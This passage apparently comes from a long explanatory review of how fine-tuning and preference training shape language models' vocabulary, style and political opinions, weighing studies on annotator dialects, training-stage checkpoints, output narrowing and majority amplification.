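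But Meta's repeated rounds of training could close the gap. If the words favoured in one round carry over into the next and raters prefer them again, the multipliers compound. Three rounds at 2.6 would give an 18-fold increase, and four would give a 47-fold increase. Meta's raters also judged answers from the best models of earlier rounds, so they would have seen more of these words as training went on.

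The average preference may also hide large differences between words. The abstracts differed in several words at once, and the experiment did not measure how much participants liked "underscore" on its own. A dislike of "nuanced" could partly offset a 58% preference for "underscore" and leave the average near 52%. But if all the words in an abstract contributed equally to the 52.4%, each would have had a smaller effect than the table shows.

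Meta's training also differed from the formula's ideal case, since Meta stopped after a limited number of steps and adjusted DPO to keep the probability of the preferred answers from falling. "Underscore" was also rare at first, at 4.3 uses per million words. Among 200,000 random pairs of 200-word answers, only about 340 would have the word in one answer but not the other, too few to detect a preference of 52.4%. The preference stage could still raise the word's frequency if SFT had already made it more common, or if the model learned from many different words to favor formal vocabulary in general.

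Juzek's group treats the size of the effect as an open question. In their November 2025 slides, *Before Ablation*, Juzek, Ming and Hernandez say that other researchers have shown small preferences causing large changes in formatting, but that this still "needs to be shown for lexical usage". They propose to vary the amount of AI-associated vocabulary in the training data and measure how the model's writing changes. In June 2026, Juzek and colleagues still listed such a controlled experiment among possible next steps, along with a search of OLMo's public SFT and preference data for the words that its instruct model overuses.

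## Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, before and after Nigerian annotators lost access

*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) attempts a comparison that Juzek and Ward did not make, between models whose annotators were known to come from different places. It compares Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, with Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. Between the two releases, in March 2024, Scale AI, one of the companies through which OpenAI had found its InstructGPT contractors, closed its Remotasks platform to workers in Nigeria. If Nigerians helped to train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1, and if annotators pass on their style, then assistant training should have shifted Llama 2 further towards Nigerian English than it shifted Llama 3.1. Chooi chose Nigerian annotators because of Hern's claim about "delve", but tested the models' style as a whole.

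### The shutdown and Meta's annotators

Remotasks offers annotation work by the task. Scale AI says in *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) that it keeps the platform separate to protect its customers' confidentiality, and it names none of them. Jon Gold, summarising an investigation by the news site Rest of World, reports that workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan lost access, and that many found out only when they tried to log in. A company spokesperson attributed the closures to "enhanced security protocols".

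Tasks on the platform varied widely. Gold mentions labelling lidar data, the laser scans that self-driving cars use to detect their surroundings. *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (Musau, 2024) lists copywriting, media labelling and AI model training among the jobs that Kenyan users took. Some workers may therefore have written or ranked answers for language models, while others did not.

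No public record shows that any of them worked on Llama 2. Chooi considers it "highly likely" that Meta used Scale, since many AI companies do and Meta later bought 49% of the firm, but the purchase came in 2025, two years after Llama 2. Meta declined to discuss its relationship with Scale when AFP asked. The two companies announced a partnership, but Fast Company Middle East describes it as a service for businesses that want to customise Llama, so it is little evidence of who annotated for Meta. Even if Meta hired Scale for Llama 2, Scale could have given the work to people in other countries.

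### How the comparison works

Chooi used the base and chat versions of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the base and instruct versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Chooi excluded Llama 3 because it came out only six weeks after the shutdown, so Nigerians might still have contributed to it. All four models answered the prompts in AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which researchers use to test chatbots. Each model's answers contained about 224,000 to 257,000 pairs of neighbouring words, such as "it is" or "of the".

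Chooi then calculated each pair's share of the total, and did the same for two collections of human writing. The Nigerian text was the written part of the Nigerian section of the International Corpus of English, about 400,000 words. The American text was a sample of the Corpus of Contemporary American English, with about seven million pairs left after Chooi removed the speech and television files.

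The Jensen-Shannon distance measures how much two such sets of shares differ. If P and Q are the two sets and M is their average, then

distance = √[½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)]

where KL is the same divergence that appears in the penalty of the preference stage, here with logarithms to base 2. Texts with identical shares have a distance of 0, and texts with no pair in common have a distance of 1. Suppose, for instance, that only two word pairs existed. If one text used them equally often and another used only the first, the distance between the texts would be 0.56.

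For each model, Chooi subtracted the distance to the Nigerian text from the distance to the American text. The larger this gap, the closer the model is to the Nigerian text relative to the American. Chooi then measured how much the gap changed between each base model and its assistant, and compared the two changes, a method called difference in differences. This removes the ordinary effects of assistant training, provided they would have been the same for both generations.

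| Model | Distance to US text | Distance to Nigerian text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.7062 | 0.6913 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.7128 | 0.6946 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.7064 | 0.6915 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.7224 | 0.7091 | 0.0133 |

The gap grew by 0.0033 for Llama 2 and shrank by 0.0016 for Llama 3.1, so the two changes differ by 0.0049. Chooi concludes that assistant training moved Llama 2 toward Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it.

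Both assistants ended up farther from both collections than their base models had been. Llama 2 Chat moved 0.0033 away from the Nigerian text and 0.0066 away from the American text. It moved "toward" Nigerian writing only in the sense that it lost less of its resemblance to Nigerian writing than to American writing. Llama 3.1 Instruct moved much farther, by 0.0176 from the Nigerian text and 0.0160 from the American text.

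### How much weight the distances can bear

Chooi gives no error bars or significance test for these figures. The final difference of 0.0049 is less than 1% of the distances it was calculated from, and the answers were generated partly at random, so a second set would have produced slightly different distances. The gaps for the two base models agree to four decimal places, which is some reason to think the noise is small, though the match could be a coincidence. Chooi has released the code, so others could estimate a margin of error by generating the answers several times or recalculating the distances on random subsets of the prompts.

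Another problem is that both base models are closer to the Nigerian text than to the American text. Chooi notes that the internet text used to train base models is mostly in US English, so a measure of dialect alone should have put them closer to the American text. The distances therefore probably reflect genre and subject matter as well as dialect. Chooi acknowledges that differences between the collections might explain the result better than style does, and found no Nigerian and American collections that matched in content.

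The distance between the two assistants is 0.6011, less than the distance between either one and its own base model (0.6486 for Llama 2 and 0.6691 for Llama 3.1). Part of the reason is that assistants answer the question and base models often don't. Asked for actors who started on Broadway, the Llama 3.1 base model described Broadway instead, then repeated the description. Assistant training seems to have changed the word pairs in mostly the same way in both generations, and the possible Nigerian influence is small by comparison.

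### Contractions

To find out which word pairs lay behind the result, Chooi gave each one a score:

(Nigerian share − US share) × (change in Llama 2 − change in Llama 3.1)

Each change is the assistant's share minus the base model's. A pair scores highly if it is more common in the Nigerian text and assistant training raised it more in Llama 2 than in Llama 3.1. It also scores highly if both differences are reversed, so Chooi listed the two kinds of pair separately.

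The ten highest-scoring pairs on the Nigerian and Llama 2 side include "it is", "is not", "should be" and "such as". On the American and Llama 3.1 side they include "it's a", "it's not", "do you" and "and then". Chooi points out that contractions appear only on the American side. Most Nigerians learn English at school rather than at home, and they treat formal English as a sign of education. Some use "colloquial English" to mean bad English. Annotators with these habits could have taught Llama 2 to write "it is" where an American would write "it's".

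Chooi considers two objections to this explanation. One is that younger Nigerians, who may make up most of the annotators, do use contractions. In a 2018 survey by Ebibi and colleagues, 87% of students at a Nigerian college used them in writing. Chooi replies that the existence of such a survey implies a strong stigma, and that most of the students who used contractions said it affected their fluency. This reply is weak because a stigma that 87% of students ignore would not have kept many contractions out of the annotators' answers.

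The other objection is that assistant training makes any model more formal. Chooi answers that both assistants should then avoid contractions, whereas Llama 3.1 moved toward them. But the score can't establish that Llama 3.1 did so, because it measures only the difference between the two models' changes. If training had made "it's a" rarer in both models, and more so in Llama 2, the pair could still have appeared on the American list. Chooi does not report how often each model used contractions, although the paper's abstract says that Llama 2 used "significantly fewer". Llama 2 Chat used at least one, "I'll", in a travel post among the paper's sample answers.

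Genre could also explain the contractions. The American list includes "do you", "I was" and "and then", which are typical of conversation and storytelling, while "such as", "can be" and "should be" are typical of explanation. If the American collection contains more stories and dialogue than the Nigerian one, an assistant that writes explanatory prose will look more Nigerian, whoever trained it.

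### The counts for "delve"

Chooi also counted the word pairs that contained "delve" in some form:

| Text | Pairs with "delve" | All pairs | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian | 5 | 400,782 | 12.5 |
| American | 22 | 7,004,385 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2 base | 1 | 256,597 | 3.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 7 | 223,695 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 2 | 243,634 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 12 | 243,718 | 49.2 |

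The rate in the Nigerian text is about four times the American rate. This is the comparison needed to test Hern's claim, and it supports him, but it is based on five word pairs. A word in the middle of a sentence belongs to two pairs, so the five may come from as few as three uses of the word, perhaps by one or two writers.

Assistant training multiplied the rate by about eight in Llama 2 and by about six in Llama 3.1. Chooi declines to credit Nigerian annotators with the larger increase because the counts are so low. One more such pair from the Llama 2 base model would have cut its increase from eightfold to fourfold. Llama 3.1 Instruct used "delve" more often than Llama 2 Chat, although Nigerians had supposedly stopped contributing by then. With counts of 12 and 7, that difference could easily be chance as well.

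### What else changed between the models

Kenyans and Pakistanis lost access to Remotasks in the same month as Nigerians, so a real trace of the platform's workers could come from any of the three groups. Chooi suggests checking whether the models show a similar shift for Kenyan English but not for Philippine English, since the shutdown did not affect annotators in the Philippines. New Zealand English could be another check, because few New Zealanders are likely to do this work.

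The shutdown may not have removed Nigerian influence from Llama 3.1 either, because Meta could have reused demonstrations and comparisons collected before March 2024, and some Nigerians may have kept working under other names. Okeke's *Nigeria's AI Training Workers Are Being Locked Out* (2026) describes a black market in foreign accounts for annotation platforms, including Outlier, Remotasks' better-paid sister platform. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, owners of American and European accounts also hire people, usually in the global south, to do the work for a share of the pay.

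Meta also changed its training methods, using reinforcement learning for Llama 2 and DPO for Llama 3.1. Models wrote many of the demonstrations for Llama 3.1, and less human writing among them could change a model's style even if the raters stayed the same. Chooi concedes that the choice of SFT data may have differed between the two. The models also differ in size, and Chooi notes that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 would have been a fairer match for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

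The study is therefore only weak evidence on whether a group of annotators leaves a trace, since each generation provides just one pair of models. Like the earlier comparisons of base models with their assistants, it can't show whether writing examples or ranking answers would have left the trace. Llama 2's annotators did both, and Meta also used rejection sampling, training the 13-billion-parameter version partly on the best answers from its largest Llama 2 model.

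Chooi proposes a cleaner experiment. Researchers would give identical base models the same SFT, then train each with annotators from a different English-speaking population. Apart from random variation between training runs, any difference in dialect between the finished models would have to come from the annotators. If the annotators only ranked answers, the experiment would isolate the effect of comparisons. To measure the effect of demonstrations, researchers would need a second version in which the different populations wrote the SFT answers and the comparisons stayed the same.

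## Models released with a checkpoint after each training stage

In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave oddly uniform answers. When asked "are bugs real?", the model replied almost every time that the question had no one answer. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the base model, davinci, spread its choices fairly evenly. janus blamed RLHF, and the essay's title originally ended with "due to RLHF".

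But OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus learned this from several sources and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI then described its method, which readers summarised below the correction as SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports that text-davinci-002 showed more mode collapse than OpenAI's RLHF model.

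This doesn't rule out ratings as the cause, because labelers' ratings decided which model answers went into SFT. OpenAI's Jan Leike said those answers came from "a mix of previously trained models". One reader pointed out that if some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have copied their narrowness. With a labelled checkpoint from each stage, janus could have seen which kind of training came before the change.

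### What a checkpoint can show

Some developers now publish a checkpoint after each training stage. The Allen Institute for AI has released checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO and after a final round of reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 has its own base model, while Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1.

Researchers can give every checkpoint the same prompts. Since the checkpoints were all trained from the same base model, any difference between one and the next comes from the training in between, apart from chance variation in the answers. The Llama comparisons by Juzek and Ward and by Chooi could measure only the combined effect of SFT and the preference stage.

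Without checkpoints, it is easy to draw the wrong conclusion about RLHF. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, compared four base models with their finished versions on 24 features of style, such as headers and the phrase "delve into". The average overuse of these features changed by +1,194%, +174%, −14% and +138%, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Mahapatra concludes that RLHF does not make the overuse worse. But changes this large can fail a significance test because the measurements are noisy, and the comparison can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of SFT.

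### One-word answers

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) used checkpoints to study how different models come to give the same answers. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Oak made up 95% of the answers about trees. When the prompt was simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

Parikh scores each of a model's answers by taking the negative base-2 logarithm of that answer's share of the other models' answers. An answer that makes up half of the others' answers scores 1 bit, and one that makes up a quarter scores 2 bits. A small correction keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer. The average score over all of the model's answers measures how far they are from the other models' usual answers.

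Parikh then gave the same prompts to the checkpoints of three models, 20 times per prompt:

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

In OLMo 3.1 32B, SFT accounts for 92% of the total fall. The share of its answers that matched the other models' most common answer rose from 23% to 54% after SFT and to 58% after DPO. In Tülu 3, the later stages moved the model slightly away from the usual answers.

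The first step looks larger than it is because a base model continues text and may not answer the question at all, so part of the fall comes from learning to answer. Parikh therefore also measured the probabilities that each checkpoint gave to about six popular answers per category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but SFT strengthened the preference, raising the favourite's share of the probability among those candidates from 44% to 58%.

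Most of these favourites can't have come from annotators, since the model preferred them before it had seen any demonstrations. They aren't simply the most frequent words either. The 105 models' most popular answer was more common in ordinary text than any of their other answers in only 14 of the 96 categories.

### How "serendipity" appeared and faded

"Serendipity" followed a different pattern. Parikh asked each checkpoint of OLMo 3.1 32B about 200 times to pick a word. The base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 valid answers. After SFT it was the top choice, with 27 of 198 answers, or 14%. DPO reduced it to 7% and reinforcement learning to 2%. Comparing only the base and final models would have shown a rise from 0% to 2%, but not the peak after SFT or the drop after DPO.

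Only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples contain "serendipity", about one in 5,400. But the overall rate matters less than the rate in answers to similar requests. Parikh found a possible source in the examples that teach the model to use software tools. Some include a made-up tool that returns random words, and it returns "serendipity" most often (21 times).

This is only a correlation. Parikh suggests testing it by training a model with and without those examples. SFT doesn't always produce the habit, since the two smaller models never chose the word in 50 tries at any stage. If their true rate had been 14%, the chance of that result at a given stage would have been about one in 2,000.

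### "Not X, but Y" in Mandarin

The census can't measure style because its answers are only one word long. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin pattern *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), which readers associate with AI writing. They counted it in answers to 1,061 Chinese prompts and compared the rate with the rate in a collection of human writing, including student essays and answers from online communities.

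People used the pattern 0.94 times per 10,000 Chinese characters. Five commercial models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times. The twelve open checkpoints used it between 0 and 1.41 times, and most used it less than people did, with ten below 0.5. The human rate is uncertain because it comes from only 38 uses, but the gap between the open and commercial models doesn't depend on it.

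The twelve checkpoints belong to five model families with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each. All five have a base and an SFT checkpoint, and two also have a DPO checkpoint. The pattern became more common at every step. These are the increases per 10,000 characters, this time counting characters of every kind:

| Family | At SFT | At DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | 0.015 | No checkpoint |
| Tülu 3 | 0.019 | 0.154 |
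| OLMo 2 | 0.077 | 0.124 |
| MiMo | 0.131 | No checkpoint |
| InternLM2 | 0.165 | No checkpoint |

In both families with a DPO checkpoint, DPO added more uses of the pattern than SFT did, the reverse of the census result. In Tülu 3, DPO's increase was eight times SFT's, but it was still only one extra use in about 65,000 characters. The SFT increases also depend on which answers are counted. OLMo 2's becomes a decrease if answers that hit the length limit are left out, and much of MiMo's comes from answers that repeat the pattern over and over.

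If DPO teaches the pattern, the preferred answers in its training data should contain it more often than the rejected ones. Peng and colleagues found no clear difference after adjusting for the length of the answers and how much of each was in Chinese. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.95 for Tülu 3 and 1.04 for OLMo 2, and 1, which would mean no preference, is well inside both confidence intervals. Before adjustment, the pattern was more common in preferred answers, appearing in 86 preferred and 75 rejected answers in Tülu 3's data, and in 253 preferred and 200 rejected answers in OLMo 2's. The two datasets are not independent checks, since nearly all of Tülu 3's prompts also appear in OLMo 2's.

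Tests of reward models provide some separate evidence that preference training could favour the pattern. Peng and colleagues took answers in which the contrast was correct but unnecessary, and reordered the contrast to "Y, not X". Three of the five reward models they tested preferred the original order in 68% to 77% of comparisons, excluding ties. A fourth slightly preferred the original order, and the fifth preferred the reordered version. A developer's choice of reward model could therefore affect how often the pattern appears.

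None of this explains why the commercial models use the pattern so much. Their developers don't publish checkpoints from each training stage, and the open models that have them barely use the pattern.

### Two pipelines become more alike

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared longer English answers from OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 after each training stage, using 25 measures of content and form. One measure was the distance between the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's overall meaning. This distance fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. The two models' answers also shared more wording. The Allen Institute for AI made both models, so shared methods or data may explain part of this convergence.

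Differences in form between the two models followed another course. Many became pronounced at SFT, including those in how the models opened and closed their answers. By the end of training, the models differed even more in their openings, closings and use of headers, but less in how densely they used lists. The difference in vocabulary variety grew at DPO and then shrank.

This study can't measure how much SFT itself changed, because the base models needed sample answers in the prompt to respond usefully. Qiu and colleagues therefore treat the base models only as a reference point. Their results suggest that SFT gives a model many of its recognisable conventions, and that DPO can then strengthen or weaken each of them.

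### Whether outputs narrow at SFT or at the preference stage

Researchers disagree about when a model starts giving much the same answer every time. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, places this at DPO. Liu sampled ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and counted the questions for which all ten fell into one group of similar answers. For Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral, the share was 0.0% in the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. The model's uncertainty about each next token also fell more at DPO, from 1.055 to 0.776 nats, than at SFT, where it fell from 1.175 to 1.055. (A nat is a unit of uncertainty based on natural logarithms.)

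Fortier, Chen and West (2026) find in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that most of the narrowing is present after SFT. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models and compared the answers' embeddings. After SFT, the average similarity was already above 0.7 for most requests, and the later stages raised it only modestly. Parikh, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) reach a similar view in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, using tasks that ask for random outputs. They conclude that SFT fixes the model on answers the base model already favoured and that preference training makes smaller adjustments. The two papers are not fully independent, because West co-wrote both.

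Liu and Fortier and colleagues measure different things. Liu counts a question only when all ten answers fall into a single group. If SFT reduced ten different answers to two, the count would not change, and if DPO then reduced the two to one, the whole reduction would appear to come from DPO. Liu's main method also groups answers by shared word pairs, whereas Fortier and colleagues use embeddings to compare overall meaning. In Liu's main test, the share of questions with a single group was 40% by word pairs and 79% by embeddings. But Qiu and colleagues found that embeddings had no significant correlation with people's judgments of whether two answers were similar in form, so Fortier and colleagues' result is weak evidence of when a model acquires its style.

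The results also differ between models. Liu's evidence that DPO narrows answers comes from Zephyr. For Tülu 3, which all three studies tested, Liu found that the answers fell into a single group for only 0.5% of questions, even at the end of training. Parikh found that the spread of Tülu 3's one-word answers fell clearly at SFT and hardly changed afterwards. None of the three studies found that preference training greatly narrowed Tülu 3's own answers. Qiu and colleagues report that *Where Does Output Diversity Collapse in Post-Training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) concludes that the stage at which diversity falls depends on the training data and the pipeline. That fits these results better than a general rule that either SFT or DPO is responsible.

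### Whether SFT creates the narrowness or reveals it

Fortier and colleagues left base models out of their comparison of stages, so they ran separate experiments to find out what SFT adds. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test. When they then asked for metaphors about those topics, the model still clearly favoured one image for four of the five, such as a river for time.

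Next they added one metaphor for each test topic. When the metaphor used the image that was already the model's most common, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. Food metaphors such as "Time is a sandwich" had no effect, even though the test prompt had the same wording as the training example. The model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

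In a follow-up experiment, Fortier and colleagues repeated the unusual metaphor for time five to seven times, in less than 1% of the examples, and the model learned it. Their conclusion that SFT can amplify a preference but not introduce one is therefore too strong. An odd phrase that one annotator uses once may leave no trace, but the model could still learn one that many annotators use or that one prolific annotator repeats.

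### Whose style it is

The checkpoints show when a habit appears, but they don't link it to a group of people when models wrote most of the training text, as they did for OLMo 3. If a phrase becomes more common at SFT, it may come from the models that wrote the demonstrations, or SFT may have strengthened a tendency of the base model. The phrase may even have first arisen from ranking, if the models that wrote the demonstrations had been through preference training themselves, much as the reader of janus's correction suspected.

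Researchers have traced the word "serendipity" further than any other, back to a made-up software tool. To trace a word to annotators in Lagos or Manila in the same way, they would need checkpoints from a model trained on human demonstrations and comparisons, and a record of who produced each one.

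## Opinions traced through fine-tuning and preference training

Annotators can leave their opinions in a model as well as their word choices. Researchers first used surveys to look for opinions that models share with groups of people. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues released OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, with separate answers for 60 groups defined by party, religion, education and other attributes. They compared language models' answers with each group's. As Bhatia and colleagues point out, this and similar work mostly tested finished models, so researchers could tell whose opinions a model's answers resembled but not which stage of training was responsible.

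### How SFT changed the models' stances

Bhatia and colleagues trained models themselves and tested them at many points during training. They started from four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. For SFT, they used one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains instructions and answers that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated from 175 human-written examples.

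The test had 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The questions came from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier project. The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Bhatia and colleagues averaged the probability that GPT-4o gave each label. If the average for "support" rises from 0.30 to 0.45 during a training stage, the drift is +0.15. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the judgments and agreed with 92%.

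SFT changed the models' stances early and, in some cases, by a lot. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama was trained on WildChat, its neutral score on immigration rose by 0.38, coming close to its peak within the first 9% of training. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 500 steps out of about 6,000, so most of the change had happened by about the first checkpoint. The same base model trained on Alpaca became more supportive of immigration (+0.15) but hardly more neutral (+0.01).

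The datasets account for the difference. Among the examples related to the test topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. The model trained on WildChat had therefore mostly learned from GPT-3.5 to decline to take a side. Neither dataset's developers had set out to teach opinions.

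Some of the change after SFT could come from the models learning to answer questions at all, as in the one-word census. But GPT-4o would probably label a rambling or irrelevant answer as neutral, so learning to answer should have made the models less neutral. That might explain some of the shift on Alpaca, but not the shift on WildChat.

### The claim that preference training changes little

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs from each. They compared three methods: PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm often used for RLHF; DPO; and SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO that has no reference model. They conclude that preference training causes "minimal to no value drift". Their results for UltraFeedback are less clear-cut. These are the changes in support:

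| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

SimPO changed support for climate action more than SFT on Alpaca raised support for immigration (0.15). With 50 questions per topic, a change of 0.05 may be noise, but a change of 0.27 is hard to explain that way. So "little" fairly describes DPO's effect on support, but not SimPO's, or PPO's on climate.

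Most of the new support for climate action replaced neutral answers. Under SimPO, the neutral score fell by 0.24 and opposition by only 0.03. The preference data could have caused this by favouring answers that engage with the question over refusals, even without favouring climate action. The model would then take a position more often, and usually the one it already leaned towards.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the cases of small drift to a small "value gap", meaning that the preferred and rejected answers in a pair express nearly the same values. They estimated the stance of each answer and found that, in both datasets, the stances in most pairs differed very little. The answers differed mainly in length, tone and style. If both answers in a pair support immigration, a model can't learn from the choice between them whether to support it.

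Such pairs can still teach a model how to write, so comparisons that change its opinions only slightly may also change its vocabulary.

### Pairs of answers that disagree

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a large value gap. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the two preference datasets and had a Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset the supportive answer always won, and in the other it always lost. The table shows how much the winning stance on immigration gained:

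| SFT dataset | Winning stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| WildChat | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Alpaca | Support | +0.07 | +0.28 | +0.06 |
| Alpaca | Oppose | +0.37 | +0.26 | −0.02 |

DPO could now change a model's opinions substantially. In the Llama model trained on WildChat, support for abortion rose by 0.84 or opposition rose by 0.90, depending only on which answer in each pair was marked as preferred. The model had been almost entirely neutral after SFT, so DPO replaced its earlier stance.

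The differences between the methods are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues say that PPO largely preserves the opinions from SFT because its penalty keeps the model near the reference model. The WildChat results fit this explanation. But when the model had been trained on Alpaca and preference training favored the opposing answers, PPO raised opposition by up to 0.54 (on economic policy), and by more than DPO did on eight of the 11 topics. The paper prints identical drifts for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, presumably because of a copying error, so the two sets count as only one result.

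DPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was also 20 times as high as PPO's or SimPO's. Each method has its own usual settings, but some of DPO's larger effect could come from the larger steps. Bhatia and colleagues also found that DPO changed opinions more with a higher β. The formula for the optimum predicts the opposite, but these runs may have stopped well short of the optimum.

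### Mixing two groups' answers

Bhatia and colleagues' synthetic pairs always favored one side. Real annotators disagree, so it also matters what a model learns when, say, 70% of them hold one opinion and 30% another. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions from OpinionQA.

They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions on party, 156 on education and 104 on religion. For training, they reworded half of the questions in 25 ways each, and they held back the other half. They made 11 versions of the training data, in which the first group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100%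 in steps of 10 points.

Three base models, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, went through five sequences of training: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or by both in either order. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Every stage before the last used a 50-50 mixture, so a lopsided result would have to come mainly from the last stage.

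Liu and colleagues measured how often a model's answer matched each group's most common answer. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and 85% of the model's matching answers are Democratic, the model has amplified the majority by 15 points. Averaged over the mixtures from 10% to 90%, leaving out 50%, a model that always gave the majority's answer would score +25. One that reproduced the mixture would score 0, and one that stayed evenly balanced would score −25. Averaging the published results over the three models and three attributes gives:

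| Training | Amplification on questions covered in training |
|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 |

All five sequences amplified the majority on average, and those ending in GRPO did so least. Of the 45 combinations of model, attribute and sequence, only one scored below zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO has less to learn from when a model is already confident. If all the sampled answers choose the same option, their scores hardly differ. DPO makes models confident, which could explain why GRPO had the weakest effect when it followed DPO.

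The test counts only the model's most probable option, so after SFT the model's top answers can exaggerate a majority even when its probabilities match the data. A model that has learned a 70-30 mixture perfectly gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.7, so the test counts that answer every time.

Liu and colleagues checked for this with a second score that uses all the model's probabilities. Amplification shrank, most of all for SFT, but did not disappear. But the second score can also exaggerate, because it measures how close the model is to the two groups' survey answers, which are often similar. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose the first of two options. A model that gives that option a probability of 0.7 would get the highest possible Democratic score, even if it had only copied a 70-30 mixture. The evidence that SFT amplifies a majority in the model's probabilities,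 and not just in its top answers, is therefore weak.

In theory, DPO amplifies the majority's preference in the model's probabilities. At the β of 0.1 that Liu and colleagues used, training to completion on a 60-40 preference would turn an even split between two answers into 98% for the majority's choice.

Amplification mostly disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Their answers then followed the mixture in the data fairly closely.

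The training also affected answers to questions it had not covered, though usually less. After SFT, the average score on these questions was about 0 for party, −3 for religion and −12 for education, so party opinions carried over to new questions almost in proportion to the mixture. If annotators had the same effect, a politically lopsided group could influence a model's answers to questions that none of them had seen.

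### Undoing an opinion

Liu and colleagues also tested how easily later training can undo an opinion. They used SFT to train Llama 3.1 on each of the 11 party mixtures, which produced models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. They then trained each model again on new mixtures.

The first round of SFT hardly mattered after a second round. For every model, the new mixture that produced an even balance was between 40% and 60% Democratic. But after DPO on a 50-50 mixture, the models stayed close to where they had started. SFT's learning rate was 40 times as high as DPO's, which could explain part of the difference.

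But the formulas for SFT and DPO predict the same pattern. Unlike SFT, DPO starts from the model's existing odds, and an even split of preferences leaves those odds unchanged. If a model favours the Republican answer by 1,000 to 1, then at a β of 0.1 about 67% of comparisons must favour the Democratic answer to make the odds even. In the experiment, the model trained only on Republican answers still leaned Republican after DPO with 60% Democratic wins, was roughly balanced at 70%, and leaned Democratic at 80%.

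GRPO could not move that model to an even balance, even when it rewarded only Democratic answers. This is probably because the model almost never gave a Democratic answer, so GRPO had almost nothing to reward. The same problem arises with a word that has almost no probability in the reference model. DPO did not have this problem because the researchers supplied both answers in every pair.

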